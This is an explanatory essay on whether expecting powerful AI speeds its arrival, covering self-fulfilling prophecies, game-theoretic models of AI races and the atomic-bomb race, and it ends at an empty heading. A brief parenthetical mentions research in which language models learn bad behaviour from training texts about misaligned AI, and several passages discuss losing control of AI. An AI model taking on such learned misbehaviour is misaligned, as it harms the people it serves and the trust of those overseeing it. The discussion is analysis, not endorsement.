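# Self-fulfilling beliefs about the AI race: does expecting powerful AI make people build it sooner?

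## What it means for a belief to speed up AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all such work. The companies and institutes that build the most capable models are called frontier laboratories, and several of them openly aim to build AGI or superintelligence. Estimates of when either will arrive are called timelines. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put even odds on AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that timelines have since shortened quickly and that a few researchers think AGI is already here.

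Some of the people who forecast when powerful AI will arrive also build AI, so they can probably affect the date, although most people read a timeline as they would a weather forecast. Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, talked candidly about the risks of AI in a 2011 interview, a year after the company began; NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* recounts it. Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity"; a forum page, *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts machine intelligence*, reproduces the text. By that summer Elon Musk had given $10 million for research on the dangers, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). In December he and Altman became co-chairs of a new laboratory, OpenAI. Slate Star Codex's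 blog post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) responded to the announcement with alarm.

Altman has since drawn the connection himself, remarking that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent much of his career writing that AI could kill everyone, had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. The forum post *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* cites that remark as its first piece of evidence. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly writes that people who voice fears of extinction "have done as much to prop up and speed along industry development" as anyone. Neither claim is based on a measurement. Altman made his in passing on social media, and AI Now supports its claim with a single magazine interview.

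### Merton's bank

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, gave the standard sociological account of how a belief can make itself true. In his parable, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that the Last National Bank, which is sound, is insolvent, and depositors rush to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the withdrawals ruin the bank and the rumour comes true. Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that prompts new behaviour, which "makes the originally false conception come true". He contrasted this with predicting the return of Halley's comet, which does not affect its orbit.

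That definition applies only to beliefs that start out false. Merton thought the pattern harmful because the prophet will later cite events as proof that they were right all along, even though the bank would have survived for years without the rumour.

AI fits the definition loosely. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2045 if hardly anyone expected it, and in 2032 if many influential people did. The claim "AGI is coming" is true either way, but the belief changes the date. The prediction "AGI by 2035" would be false in the first scenario and true in the second, which is closer to Merton's case, but many of the people who founded and funded laboratories believed something vaguer. For AI, therefore, a self-fulfilling belief is one that causes actions that make it true, or truer than it would have been.

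Sociologists had their own reasons for loosening the definition. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives the example of police who attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. It may be impossible to say whether the crowd was peaceful beforehand. Biggs therefore writes of beliefs that are "false or arbitrary" and asks what would have happened if the belief had been absent or different. A teacher's high opinion of a pupil helped produce good marks if a low opinion would have led to worse ones, but not if the pupil would have done well regardless. The equivalent question for AI is when powerful AI would have arrived if people had expected something different but chips, algorithms and markets had been the same.

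Biggs also requires that at least some of those involved misread the cause and suppose that their belief simply reflected reality. The AI case is mixed, since Altman at least sees the connection. Biggs allows for such partial awareness in the case of social theories. Marxists who believe revolution is inevitable, for example, may work all the harder for it. Fisher and Severini (2025) make a similar argument in *Making AI Inevitable*, concluding that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. They trace the idea to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, who in 1993 listed the human desire for competitive advantage among the forces leading to superintelligence. Their paper analyzes arguments and contains no evidence on what motivated any particular investor or founder.

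(Researchers also speak of "self-fulfilling misalignment" when language models pick up bad behaviour from training texts about bad AI, as Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found in experiments, but that is a different matter.)

### From belief to machines and back

Expecting AGI could make it come sooner by drawing people and money into building it. Someone becomes convinced that AGI is coming and writes or talks about it, and other people start paying attention. Engineers may change jobs to work on it because they find the problem beautiful or think somebody will solve it with or without them. Investors and executives may hear a warning about an enormously powerful machine and pay more attention to the power than to the warning. Their money pays for chips and salaries. If the work goes well, it produces a more capable system, which convinces people who weren't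 persuaded by the writing, and the cycle repeats with more believers.

*The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* describes a feedback loop in which belief in powerful AI speeds up AI progress, and progress spreads the belief. Its example of the second step is Yudkowsky's career. He had written about doom for many years, but his *Time* article and TED talk came only after AI had made large advances. This is decent evidence that progress spreads the warnings, but it doesn't bear on whether the warnings caused the progress.

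Scholars of technology have studied the outward half as hype. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes promises set so far in the future that nobody can check them now. Ordinary hype fades when the product disappoints, but a promise to transform civilisation at some unspecified date can keep attracting money through many disappointments, and that money helps to build the promised technology. Belsunces Gonçalves doubts that AGI is feasible, but the mechanism would work at least as well for a technology that turned out to be feasible.

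Believing that powerful AI is coming can fund an attempt to build it, but cannot make the engineering succeed. Some self-fulfilling beliefs need only more believers. When Charles Ponzi offered Bostonians a 50 per cent return in 45 days, the sums invested quadrupled every month during the first half of 1920, Biggs reports, although no working investment lay behind them. Ponzi paid earlier investors with later deposits, and their profits attracted more investors. Investors' confidence cannot give an AI model the ability to write programs in the same way. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. Capable systems did not follow, and AI Now recalls that the programme failed even by its own standards.

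### Four beliefs that people run together

"Believing in AI" can mean believing that powerful AI is possible soon, that it is dangerous, that it is profitable, or that rivals are building it. One person may hold all four beliefs, but they are reasons for different actions.

Believing that powerful AI is possible soon gives people a reason to pay attention, and perhaps to change their field of study, but it determines little else about what they should do. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort expert opinion partly by what people expect to follow from superintelligence. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" think that its first builder will keep control of it and gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" think that nobody will keep control of it. The two groups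 largely agree about the pace of progress, but the first group has reason to build superintelligence before anyone else does, while the second has reason to stop anyone from building it.

Believing that powerful AI is dangerous is, by itself, a reason to avoid building it, to campaign for limits or to fund safety research, as Musk did. It becomes a reason to build only when someone also believes that others will build it anyway, and less carefully. Much of the puzzle about the founders concerns that second belief and whether it was true when they adopted it.

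People can invest in AI for profit without believing that AGI is coming or that AI is dangerous. An investor who thinks companies will pay for a decent writing assistant can fund a frontier laboratory while regarding talk of superintelligence as nonsense. The profit motive can also coexist with fear of AI. Altman told an audience in 2015 that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but "in the meantime, there'll be ..." Galef (2015) reports the remark in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, along with Altman's suggestion that a president should commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety.

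The belief that rivals are building powerful AI is a reason to hurry. Actors are in a race when they speed up their work mainly to reach a goal before others do. A race narrative is the public claim that a race is under way, whether or not it is. People may hurry to beat rivals even if they are unsure about everything else. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure by 2025, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats that sum as an implicit forecast of transformative AI. The same passage concedes that a firm may spend because it would be catastrophic if a competitor built transformative AI first, however likely the firm thinks that is. This greatly weakens the inference, because total spending doesn't show which belief led firms to spend.

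Belief about rivals is also the closest to Merton's original case, because it can be plainly false at the start. Merton gave the example of two nations that each believe war is inevitable and respond to each other's "defensive" preparations until war comes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI lab Anthropic, both say democracies need to develop AGI before authoritarian states do. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint based on the belief that China is already racing could cause China to start.

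Separating the four also helps explain how a warning can backfire. A writer who argues that AI will soon be powerful enough to kill everyone is claiming both that powerful AI is near and that it is dangerous, but readers can accept one claim without the other. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus accuses people who warned of imminent AGI of making officials such as Pete Hegseth, the Trump administration's defence chief, more eager for it. The accusation is hard to check because it is about motive.

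### How much a loop amplifies

Some arithmetic shows what is at stake in the size of the effect. Suppose that something outside the loop, such as a fall in the price of chips, produces one unit of progress. The progress impresses people, and they bring in effort worth a further 0.3 units. Those 0.3 units impress people in turn and bring in 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, then 0.027, and so on. Writing r for the amount that each unit brings in, the total is

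1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r), provided that r is less than 1.

If r is 0.3, the total is 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so a push worth a year of progress ends up worth about a year and five months. If r is 0.8, the total is 1/0.2, or 5, so the same push ends up worth five years. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and growth continues until chips, electricity or skilled people run short.

Only effort that would not have happened anyway counts towards r, so an engineer who would have joined a frontier laboratory regardless adds nothing to it. The higher r is, the more rounds the loop takes to approach its full effect. Three rounds after the first push, a loop with r at 0.3 has produced nearly all of its 1.43 units, while one with r at 0.8 has produced about 2.95 of its 5. If a round means raising money, building a data centre and training a model, three rounds could take years.

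AI progress also feeds further progress in ways that don't depend on beliefs about AGI. Better models earn revenue, which pays for better models, and Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering. Suppose these two kinds of feedback together return 0.5 units for each unit of progress, belief returns 0.3, and the effects simply add. One unit of progress then becomes 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5 units in total. Without belief, the total is 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2. Belief therefore adds 3 units when combined with the other feedback, whereas by itself it would add only about 0.43, turning one unit into 1.43. These values are invented, and r may not stay constant from year to year, but the example shows that commerce can drive AI while belief still matters a great deal.

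Nobody observes r. Suppose that an industry makes five units of progress in some period. Cheaper computing and new methods may have supplied all five, while investors and commentators only reacted to events. Or they may have supplied one, and a loop with r at 0.8 supplied the other four. Capability, spending and expectation rise together in both cases, so the progress curve can't distinguish them. One commenter on *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* takes the first view, saying that market forces will produce AGI sooner or later if it is possible. Another thinks that the warnings played a real part in earlier years but that profit has since become the main driver, which would mean that r for belief was once large and is now small.

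Even Merton's bank is a doubtful example of a self-fulfilling belief. Biggs reviews statistical work on American bank failures, including those in the Chicago panic of 1932, where the parable is set. The banks that failed in the 1930s already had different fundamentals from those that survived. Runs could force a sound bank to suspend withdrawals for a time, but there is little evidence that they often destroyed one. In most cases, depositors were reacting to a real problem. Finding out whether the same holds for AI would require causal tests, not just a rising curve.

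### Predictions that defeat themselves

A prediction can also cause actions that make it false. Merton called this the "suicidal prophecy", though it is more often called a self-defeating prediction. In an example from Econlib's *Unintended Consequences*, twentieth-century warnings that population growth would cause mass starvation helped spur research into farm productivity, and that research made mass starvation unlikely.

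AI forecasts could work this way. A government alarmed by a prediction of AGI within three years might restrict the largest training runs, and AGI would then not arrive in that time. The loop amplifies setbacks as much as advances. If r is 0.8, an initial loss of one unit of progress eventually grows to a total loss of five, as discouraged investors and engineers go elsewhere.

A typical warning about AI predicts that very powerful systems are coming soon and that they will do terrible harm. Readers who respond by founding a laboratory help fulfil the first prediction, while those who respond with safety research or legislation make the second less likely to come true. A founder who fears AI hopes to do both. Another commenter on the *Toxoplasma* post objects to staying silent, arguing that people would build the machines anyway, perhaps a little more slowly, but without having been warned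 of the danger. On that view, the time lost to a warning has to be weighed against any extra care it prompts.

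## When belief can start a race: the game theory

People who fear powerful AI and build it anyway are usually acting on a guess about what someone else will do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, shows when such a guess is enough to start a race and when it makes no difference.

### Two laboratories

Suppose a lab and its rival must each decide whether to hold back or race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented and show how much each side values each outcome, with the lab's payoff first.

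| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Laboratory races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A side that races alone gets 3, less than the 4 it gets if both hold back, because a rushed machine endangers its builder too. So if both hold back, neither gains by racing. If both race, neither gains by stopping, since the one that stops gets 0 instead of 2. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, which are outcomes that no player can improve on by changing course alone.

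Expectations select between the two. Let p be the chance, in the laboratory's view, that the rival races. Then:

- holding back is worth 4(1 − p) + 0p = 4 − 4p
- racing is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p

Racing is worth more when 3 − p is greater than 4 − 4p, or when p is above 1/3. A laboratory that sees a 30 per cent chance of the rival racing should hold back, and at 40 per cent it should race, although the technology and the prize are the same. If the rival reasons the same way, a rumour that raises both estimates above 1/3 will make both of them race, and each will then have good evidence that it was right about the other, much like Merton's depositors.

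If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5(1 − p) + 2p = 5 − 3p, which is more than 4 − 4p for every value of p. The laboratory does better by racing even if it is certain that the rival will hold back. The same is true for the rival, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, where beliefs about the rival no longer affect the choice.

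Beliefs about rivals therefore change the odds a player assigns to their racing, but belief in a huge prize turns the situation into a different game. Even a smaller increase in the prize makes racing worthwhile at lower odds. If the lone racer gets 3.5, racing is the better choice once p exceeds 20 per cent, and if it gets 3.9, about 5 per cent is enough.

Fear of losing has a different effect. If the payoff for being left behind in the first game falls from 0 to −6, racing is the better choice once p exceeds 1/9, so a slight suspicion can start a race. But mutual restraint remains an equilibrium however bad losing becomes, because a player who is sure that the rival will hold back is not at risk of losing. A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes this point against commentators who say that the horror of coming second rules out any agreement. In its model, the game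 stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of doom exceeds a threshold that depends only on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent.

### Is AI an arms race?

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research institute RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race between two countries, with the United States and China in mind. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The country that builds AGI first receives A and the other receives B. When only one country accelerates, the slower one still wins with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

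Against a country that keeps to the baseline, accelerating gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the loss, and in a coordination game with two equilibria, like the first game above, if it is smaller. Suppose A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, which are again invented numbers. Accelerating improves a country's chance of winning by 25 percentage points, which is worth 0.25 × 80 = 20. If c is 15, the country should accelerate whatever its rival does. If c is 30, accelerating against a rival that keeps to the baseline loses 10 overall. But if the rival accelerates, both countries lose c anyway, so accelerating too gains 20. If p is the probability that the rival accelerates, accelerating is worthwhile when 20p exceeds 10(1 − p), so the threshold is again 1/3.

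Abraham and colleagues conclude that in every version of their model, a country will want to accelerate if it believes its rival will. That result depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer increased the harm by another 25 in the example, following suit would lose 5, and a country should hold back even if its rival races. Their report lists this assumption among those that later work could change.

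It also considers a game played in rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn ordinary returns on AI until it does. Suppose that c is 15, so that accelerating alone gains a country a net 5 if AGI arrives in the current round, and that in every other round accelerating alone earns it 1 less than mutual restraint would. Restraint then holds only while the chance of AGI in a given round is below one in six, so a belief that AGI is close could end restraint that was stable when AGI seemed distant. With c at 30 the effect reverses, because a country that accelerates alone is then worse off if AGI arrives.

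Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, starts from an ordinary arms race and adds a risk of destruction. In the ordinary race, building weapons costs 1 and a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other, so each side should always build. Grace then supposes that any building at all may destroy everything both sides have. If the chance of destruction is 50 per cent, a lone builder expects −1, its passive rival −10 and two builders −6 each, while two sides that abstain keep what they have. Each side does best to copy the other. With her payoffs, this holds when the chance of destruction is between 45 and 90 per cent. Below that range a side should always build, and above it never. Grace says she made up the numbers, and she concludes only that it is far from obvious that AI is an arms race.

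A more elaborate model by Grace challenges RAND's conclusion. Each player divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of its safety work also protects the other side. Grace gives unaligned AGI a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future, and assumes a rival that spends everything on speed. In her model the best reply is to spend everything on safety, because making a reckless winner half safe is worth more than a chance of winning recklessly oneself. The disagreement with RAND depends on whether a rival would use one's safety research, which can't be determined from either model.

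Players can also be wrong about which game they are in. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that the fact that people are racing doesn't show that racing is in their interest. She imagines cities hauling giant wooden horses through their own gates, each afraid that an enemy will get one first, though nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A laboratory acts on the payoffs it expects, so one that overestimates the prize will race even when it would do better to hold back.

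*Against racing to AGI* argues for restraint by revising the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. It lowers the payoff for mutual racing because of the risks, and the payoff for racing alone because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. After these changes, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Racing is then no better than restraint if the rival is certain to hold back, but it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. The case for restraint therefore depends on the paper's further claims that cooperation brings additional benefits and that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

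### Better us than them

The players in these games are already in the field, but a founder must first decide whether to enter it. Founders often justify entering by comparing themselves with those already there. In an essay for TIME, Grace imagines a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person knows that sprinting could drown everyone but thinks, "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob." Altman reasoned similarly in a 2015 email proposing that somebody other than Google should build AI first.

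To see how far this reasoning can go, suppose one laboratory exists and every newcomer puts its own risk of causing a catastrophe at 10 per cent and everyone else's at 30 per cent. Each newcomer expects all laboratories to have equal chances of winning. It also accepts that each extra laboratory makes everyone hurry, which adds 5 percentage points to each one's risk.

If the second laboratory stays out, it expects a risk of 30 per cent. If it enters, it expects haste to bring its own risk to 15 per cent and the incumbent's to 35, for an average of 25, so entering seems to make everyone safer. The third laboratory then sees a risk of 35 per cent from each of the first two. If it enters, it expects their risks to rise to 40 per cent each and its own to be 20, for an average of 33.3 per cent, so it enters as well.

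| Laboratories after entry | Risk the newcomer expects if it stays out | Risk it expects if it enters | Risk if all are in fact equally risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 25% | 35% |
| 3 | 35% | 33.3% | 40% |
| 4 | 40% | 40% | 45% |
| 5 | 45% | 46% | 50% |

If every laboratory is in fact as risky as the newcomers think the others are, the two newcomers have raised the danger from 30 to 40 per cent, although each believed it was lowering the danger. A fourth laboratory would see no benefit in entering. A newcomer's supposed 20-point advantage counts only if it wins, so with n laboratories it is worth 20/n points. With four, that is 5 points, which only offsets the 5 points of danger added by extra haste. If haste added only 1 point, the same reasoning would draw in laboratories until there were 19.

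A founder who reasons like this may be correct. If the second laboratory really is at 10 per cent before haste, its entry reduces the danger to 25 per cent. But at most one laboratory can be 20 points safer than all the others, so when several founders believe this about their own laboratories, most of them are wrong. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formally models a related pattern, the "Saviour's Trap", which arises when players differ in how safely they would build.

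The calculation also assumes that somebody will build the machine anyway. Suppose the second founder thinks that the incumbent alone has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding, and that two competing laboratories are sure to succeed. The risk is then 0.6 × 30 = 18 per cent if the founder stays out and 25 per cent if the founder enters. Entering lowers the risk only if the incumbent's chance of succeeding alone is above about 83 per cent. A founder who sincerely and rightly believes they are the more careful builder can therefore still increase the risk by being too sure that AGI is inevitable.

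Good intentions do not remove the problem. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, consider several people who can each undertake a project that affects everyone, and who all care only about the common good. If each acts on their own judgement, the project will go ahead more often than it should, because only one person needs to judge it too favourably. Suppose the project is harmful and each of five people has an independent 20 per cent chance of mistaking it for a good idea. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder is likely to have overvalued the item.

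The potential founders who most overrate their own caution are likely to be among those who start AI laboratories. The curse is weaker when founders make the same mistakes, as they may if they have read the same books, because extra groups then add fewer independent chances of error. The remedy proposed in the published version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), is open to dispute, though the selection effect doesn't depend on it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, notes the paper's concession that history does not clearly support conformity.

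### What rivals know about each other

The best-known formal model of an AI race is about the risk of disaster and doesn't include when AI arrives. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman give each of n teams a random capability between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins, and it causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If the winner avoids a disaster, it gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. A disaster gives every team 0, so when e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

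Knowing more can make the teams less safe. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give a disaster risk of zero if neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if both capabilities are public. Teams that know neither capability have even odds of winning, and cutting safety would improve a team's odds too little to justify the risk of winning with a dangerous machine. When capabilities are public, a leader with a rival close behind knows that it must cut safety to stay in front. But when enmity is low and capability counts for little, public knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability, although complete ignorance is still the safest.

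The risk also depends on the number of teams and the enmity between them, e. With five ignorant teams instead of two, the risk rises from zero to 60 per cent. Halving enmity then brings it down to 20 per cent. A founder who comes to see a rival's success as a calamity raises e, and in this model that belief alone makes all the teams cut corners.

Information about whether a rival has stopped has a different effect. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would each prefer to stop if the other did, but each suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. Each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a delay. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria, as in the first game above. At high trust, endless racing becomes rare between two firms that are willing to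 stop if the other does. Faster news usually helps, but at intermediate trust it can first do harm because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can slow down and speed up again as safety research advances. In the model, racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is low. As the hazard rises, pacing, in which the leader waits for safety research to catch up, also becomes an equilibrium, and at high hazard it is the only one. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

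Real people respond to rivals in something like this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants' unsafe choices in a simplified AI race depended on their position and on what had happened in earlier moves. These analyses were exploratory, so they suggest a pattern more than they confirm it, and the participants were not deciding whether to found a company.

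### When would a state choose to stop?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system. A state that pauses is less likely to win, but its victory would be safe. The answer depends mainly on C, which measures how bad losing control would be on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.

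For two evenly matched states, with a winner-take-all prize and little uncertainty, their formulas give two thresholds for C. If C is below about 1.6, both states race. If C is above about 8.9, both pause, whatever they expect of each other. Between those values, each should pause if it expects the other to pause and race if it expects the other to race. A belief about the rival can therefore decide the outcome over a wide range of costs, but it stops mattering when belief in the danger is strong enough.

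When Roussel and colleagues double their measure of technological uncertainty, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. They conclude that confidence in the feasibility of superintelligence encourages racing. That is plausible, but the formulas support it only loosely. One of the two states always wins in their model, so the measure captures how far luck can outweigh a lead or a sprint, not whether superintelligence can be built. Both states also hold the same beliefs about C, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work.

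### Models of entry

Belief does not affect the number of laboratories in any of these models. RAND, Fudenberg and Koh, and Roussel and colleagues all fix the number of players at two. Armstrong and colleagues allow any number of teams but treat that number as given. They can show what happens once five teams are racing, but not whether a book or a speech caused the number of teams to rise from two to five.

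Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, come closest, because they compare industries with different numbers of firms. In their model, each firm divides its resources between safety and speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first. With more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of doom. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even when reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

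Dziuda explains why in a University of Chicago summary of the paper (UChicago Harris, 2026). A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose that winning is worth 10 if there is no catastrophe, that a catastrophe is a loss of 20 for everyone, and that the chance of catastrophe is 50%. AGI is then worth −5 on average even to the winner. If two rivals are racing regardless, a firm that stays out expects −10. A firm that joins them with a one-in-three chance of winning expects −10 + 0.5 × 10/3, or about −8.3, so it joins. This could explain why executives warn about AI, ask for regulation and keep building it, without assuming that they are hypocrites.

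The same model gives some support to the case for a careful newcomer. A firm that can convincingly commit to going slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too, and UChicago Harris describes a possible government project that would work this way. The "better us than them" calculation assumed the opposite, that every entrant speeds up the race. Which assumption fits depends on whether rivals believe the newcomer's promise to go slowly. A laboratory that must stay at the frontier to raise money will find that promise hard to make.

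The result about crowding, that more firms shift resources towards speed, also assumes that the industry's total resources are fixed. But belief might increase that total by attracting money that would not otherwise have gone into AI. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. In a small industry, the extra money may make AI safer because firms can afford more safety work as well as more speed.

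## The atomic bomb and the missile gap: races against rivals who were not racing

A country that wrongly believes its rival is racing can start a race alone. The United States did roughly this twice, first with the atomic bomb and then with long-range missiles. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) presents both episodes as warnings to people who fear AI. These cases are good tests because governments have since opened many of their files, so historians can compare what Americans feared with what their rivals were building.

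### Fear of a German bomb

Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany when Hitler took power, conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret because he saw its military uses. In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, which made such a reaction feasible, and the news soon became public. Szilárd planned to ask other physicists to keep quiet about its implications, but a bad cold delayed him. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of the chain reaction within about a week. Leading American and British physicists then agreed to stop publishing, but Joliot-Curie refused. At the end of April 1939 German scientists held a secret meeting on fission, and the German war office started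 a project.

Szilárd drafted a letter to President Roosevelt warning that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling it. Albert Einstein helped revise the letter and signed it on 2 August 1939. Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt, delivered it on 11 October, as the Carnegie Endowment (2005) recounts. Roosevelt appointed a committee, and the Army and Navy gave it $6,000. By November 1941, according to the official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000. The radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology alone had a budget of several million dollars.

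So two years of fear had achieved very little. Officials did not yet think that anyone could finish a bomb during the war. Britain's MAUD committee changed their minds in 1941 by concluding that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans supposed. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American committee, filed the British report away without showing it to his scientists, and the physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. Vannevar Bush, the government's chief science administrator, took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941.

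Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that Einstein's letter made much difference. He thinks the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945 without the British push. But the British work also began with refugees who feared a Nazi bomb, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. Fear of Germany could therefore still have been important, since a shared belief can have a large effect even if no single believer is indispensable.

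Officials committed themselves to building the atomic bomb partly because they believed it would be far cheaper than it was. Before Roosevelt gave his written approval in January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor, an American review had estimated that separating enough of the right kind of uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. The whole project cost $1.89 billion, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, and in its peak year it took 0.4 per cent of national income, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009). Ord attributes about 60 per cent of the budget to separation, which comes to more than $1.1 billion, at least eleven times the estimate.

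### Germany's decision

American alarm peaked in mid-1942. In June, Arthur Compton, who led the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that the Germans might drop atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about their work and assumed that they knew as much as he did.

The Germans were making the opposite choice. Army Ordnance had decided that fission could not affect the outcome of the war and had handed the research to a civilian council. In June 1942 the physicist Werner Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that he had doubts about a bomb, and Germany continued with modest research on reactors. After the war, British microphones picked up Heisenberg saying that he and his colleagues would not have had the "moral courage" to ask for 120,000 men in the spring of 1942, which is about how many the American project employed at its peak (Walker, *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*).

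Compton's guess had been reasonable. Walker writes in an overview for the Deutsches Museum that the two projects had achieved similar results until that summer. Heisenberg had even used the same argument, telling German leaders that they should keep funding the research because the Americans were probably working on a bomb. Belief in a rival kept the German research programme going and helped to create an industry in America. The effects differed because the two countries had different resources and different expectations of how soon they would get results.

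### Why the work went on

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no significant progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not rely on this while any real doubt remained. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told congressmen in February that the United States was probably in a race with Germany, but by June he described the race in the past tense. In November, investigators who had followed the Allied armies into Europe concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one.

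Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left on Christmas Eve 1944 and was the only scientist to leave for this reason. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls asking colleagues why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He describes these colleagues as the scientists with a social conscience and says most scientists were content to let other people decide what to do with their work. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving.

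Groves had another reason to continue. At a dinner in March 1944, Rotblat heard him say that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. In terms of the earlier games, the payoff for racing alone had risen, so the news that Germany had stopped racing mattered less. By the time the German threat had faded, finishing the bomb was also probably cheap compared with what the government had already spent. Ord calculates that 89 per cent of the money for the main separation method went into building the plant rather than running it, and construction across the project had peaked by early 1944.

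Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first atomic test. Szilárd and about 70 other scientists petitioned against using the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused to surrender, but the petition never reached President Truman. Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb, he "would have never lifted a finger," according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*.

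### Did the American bomb create a Soviet one?

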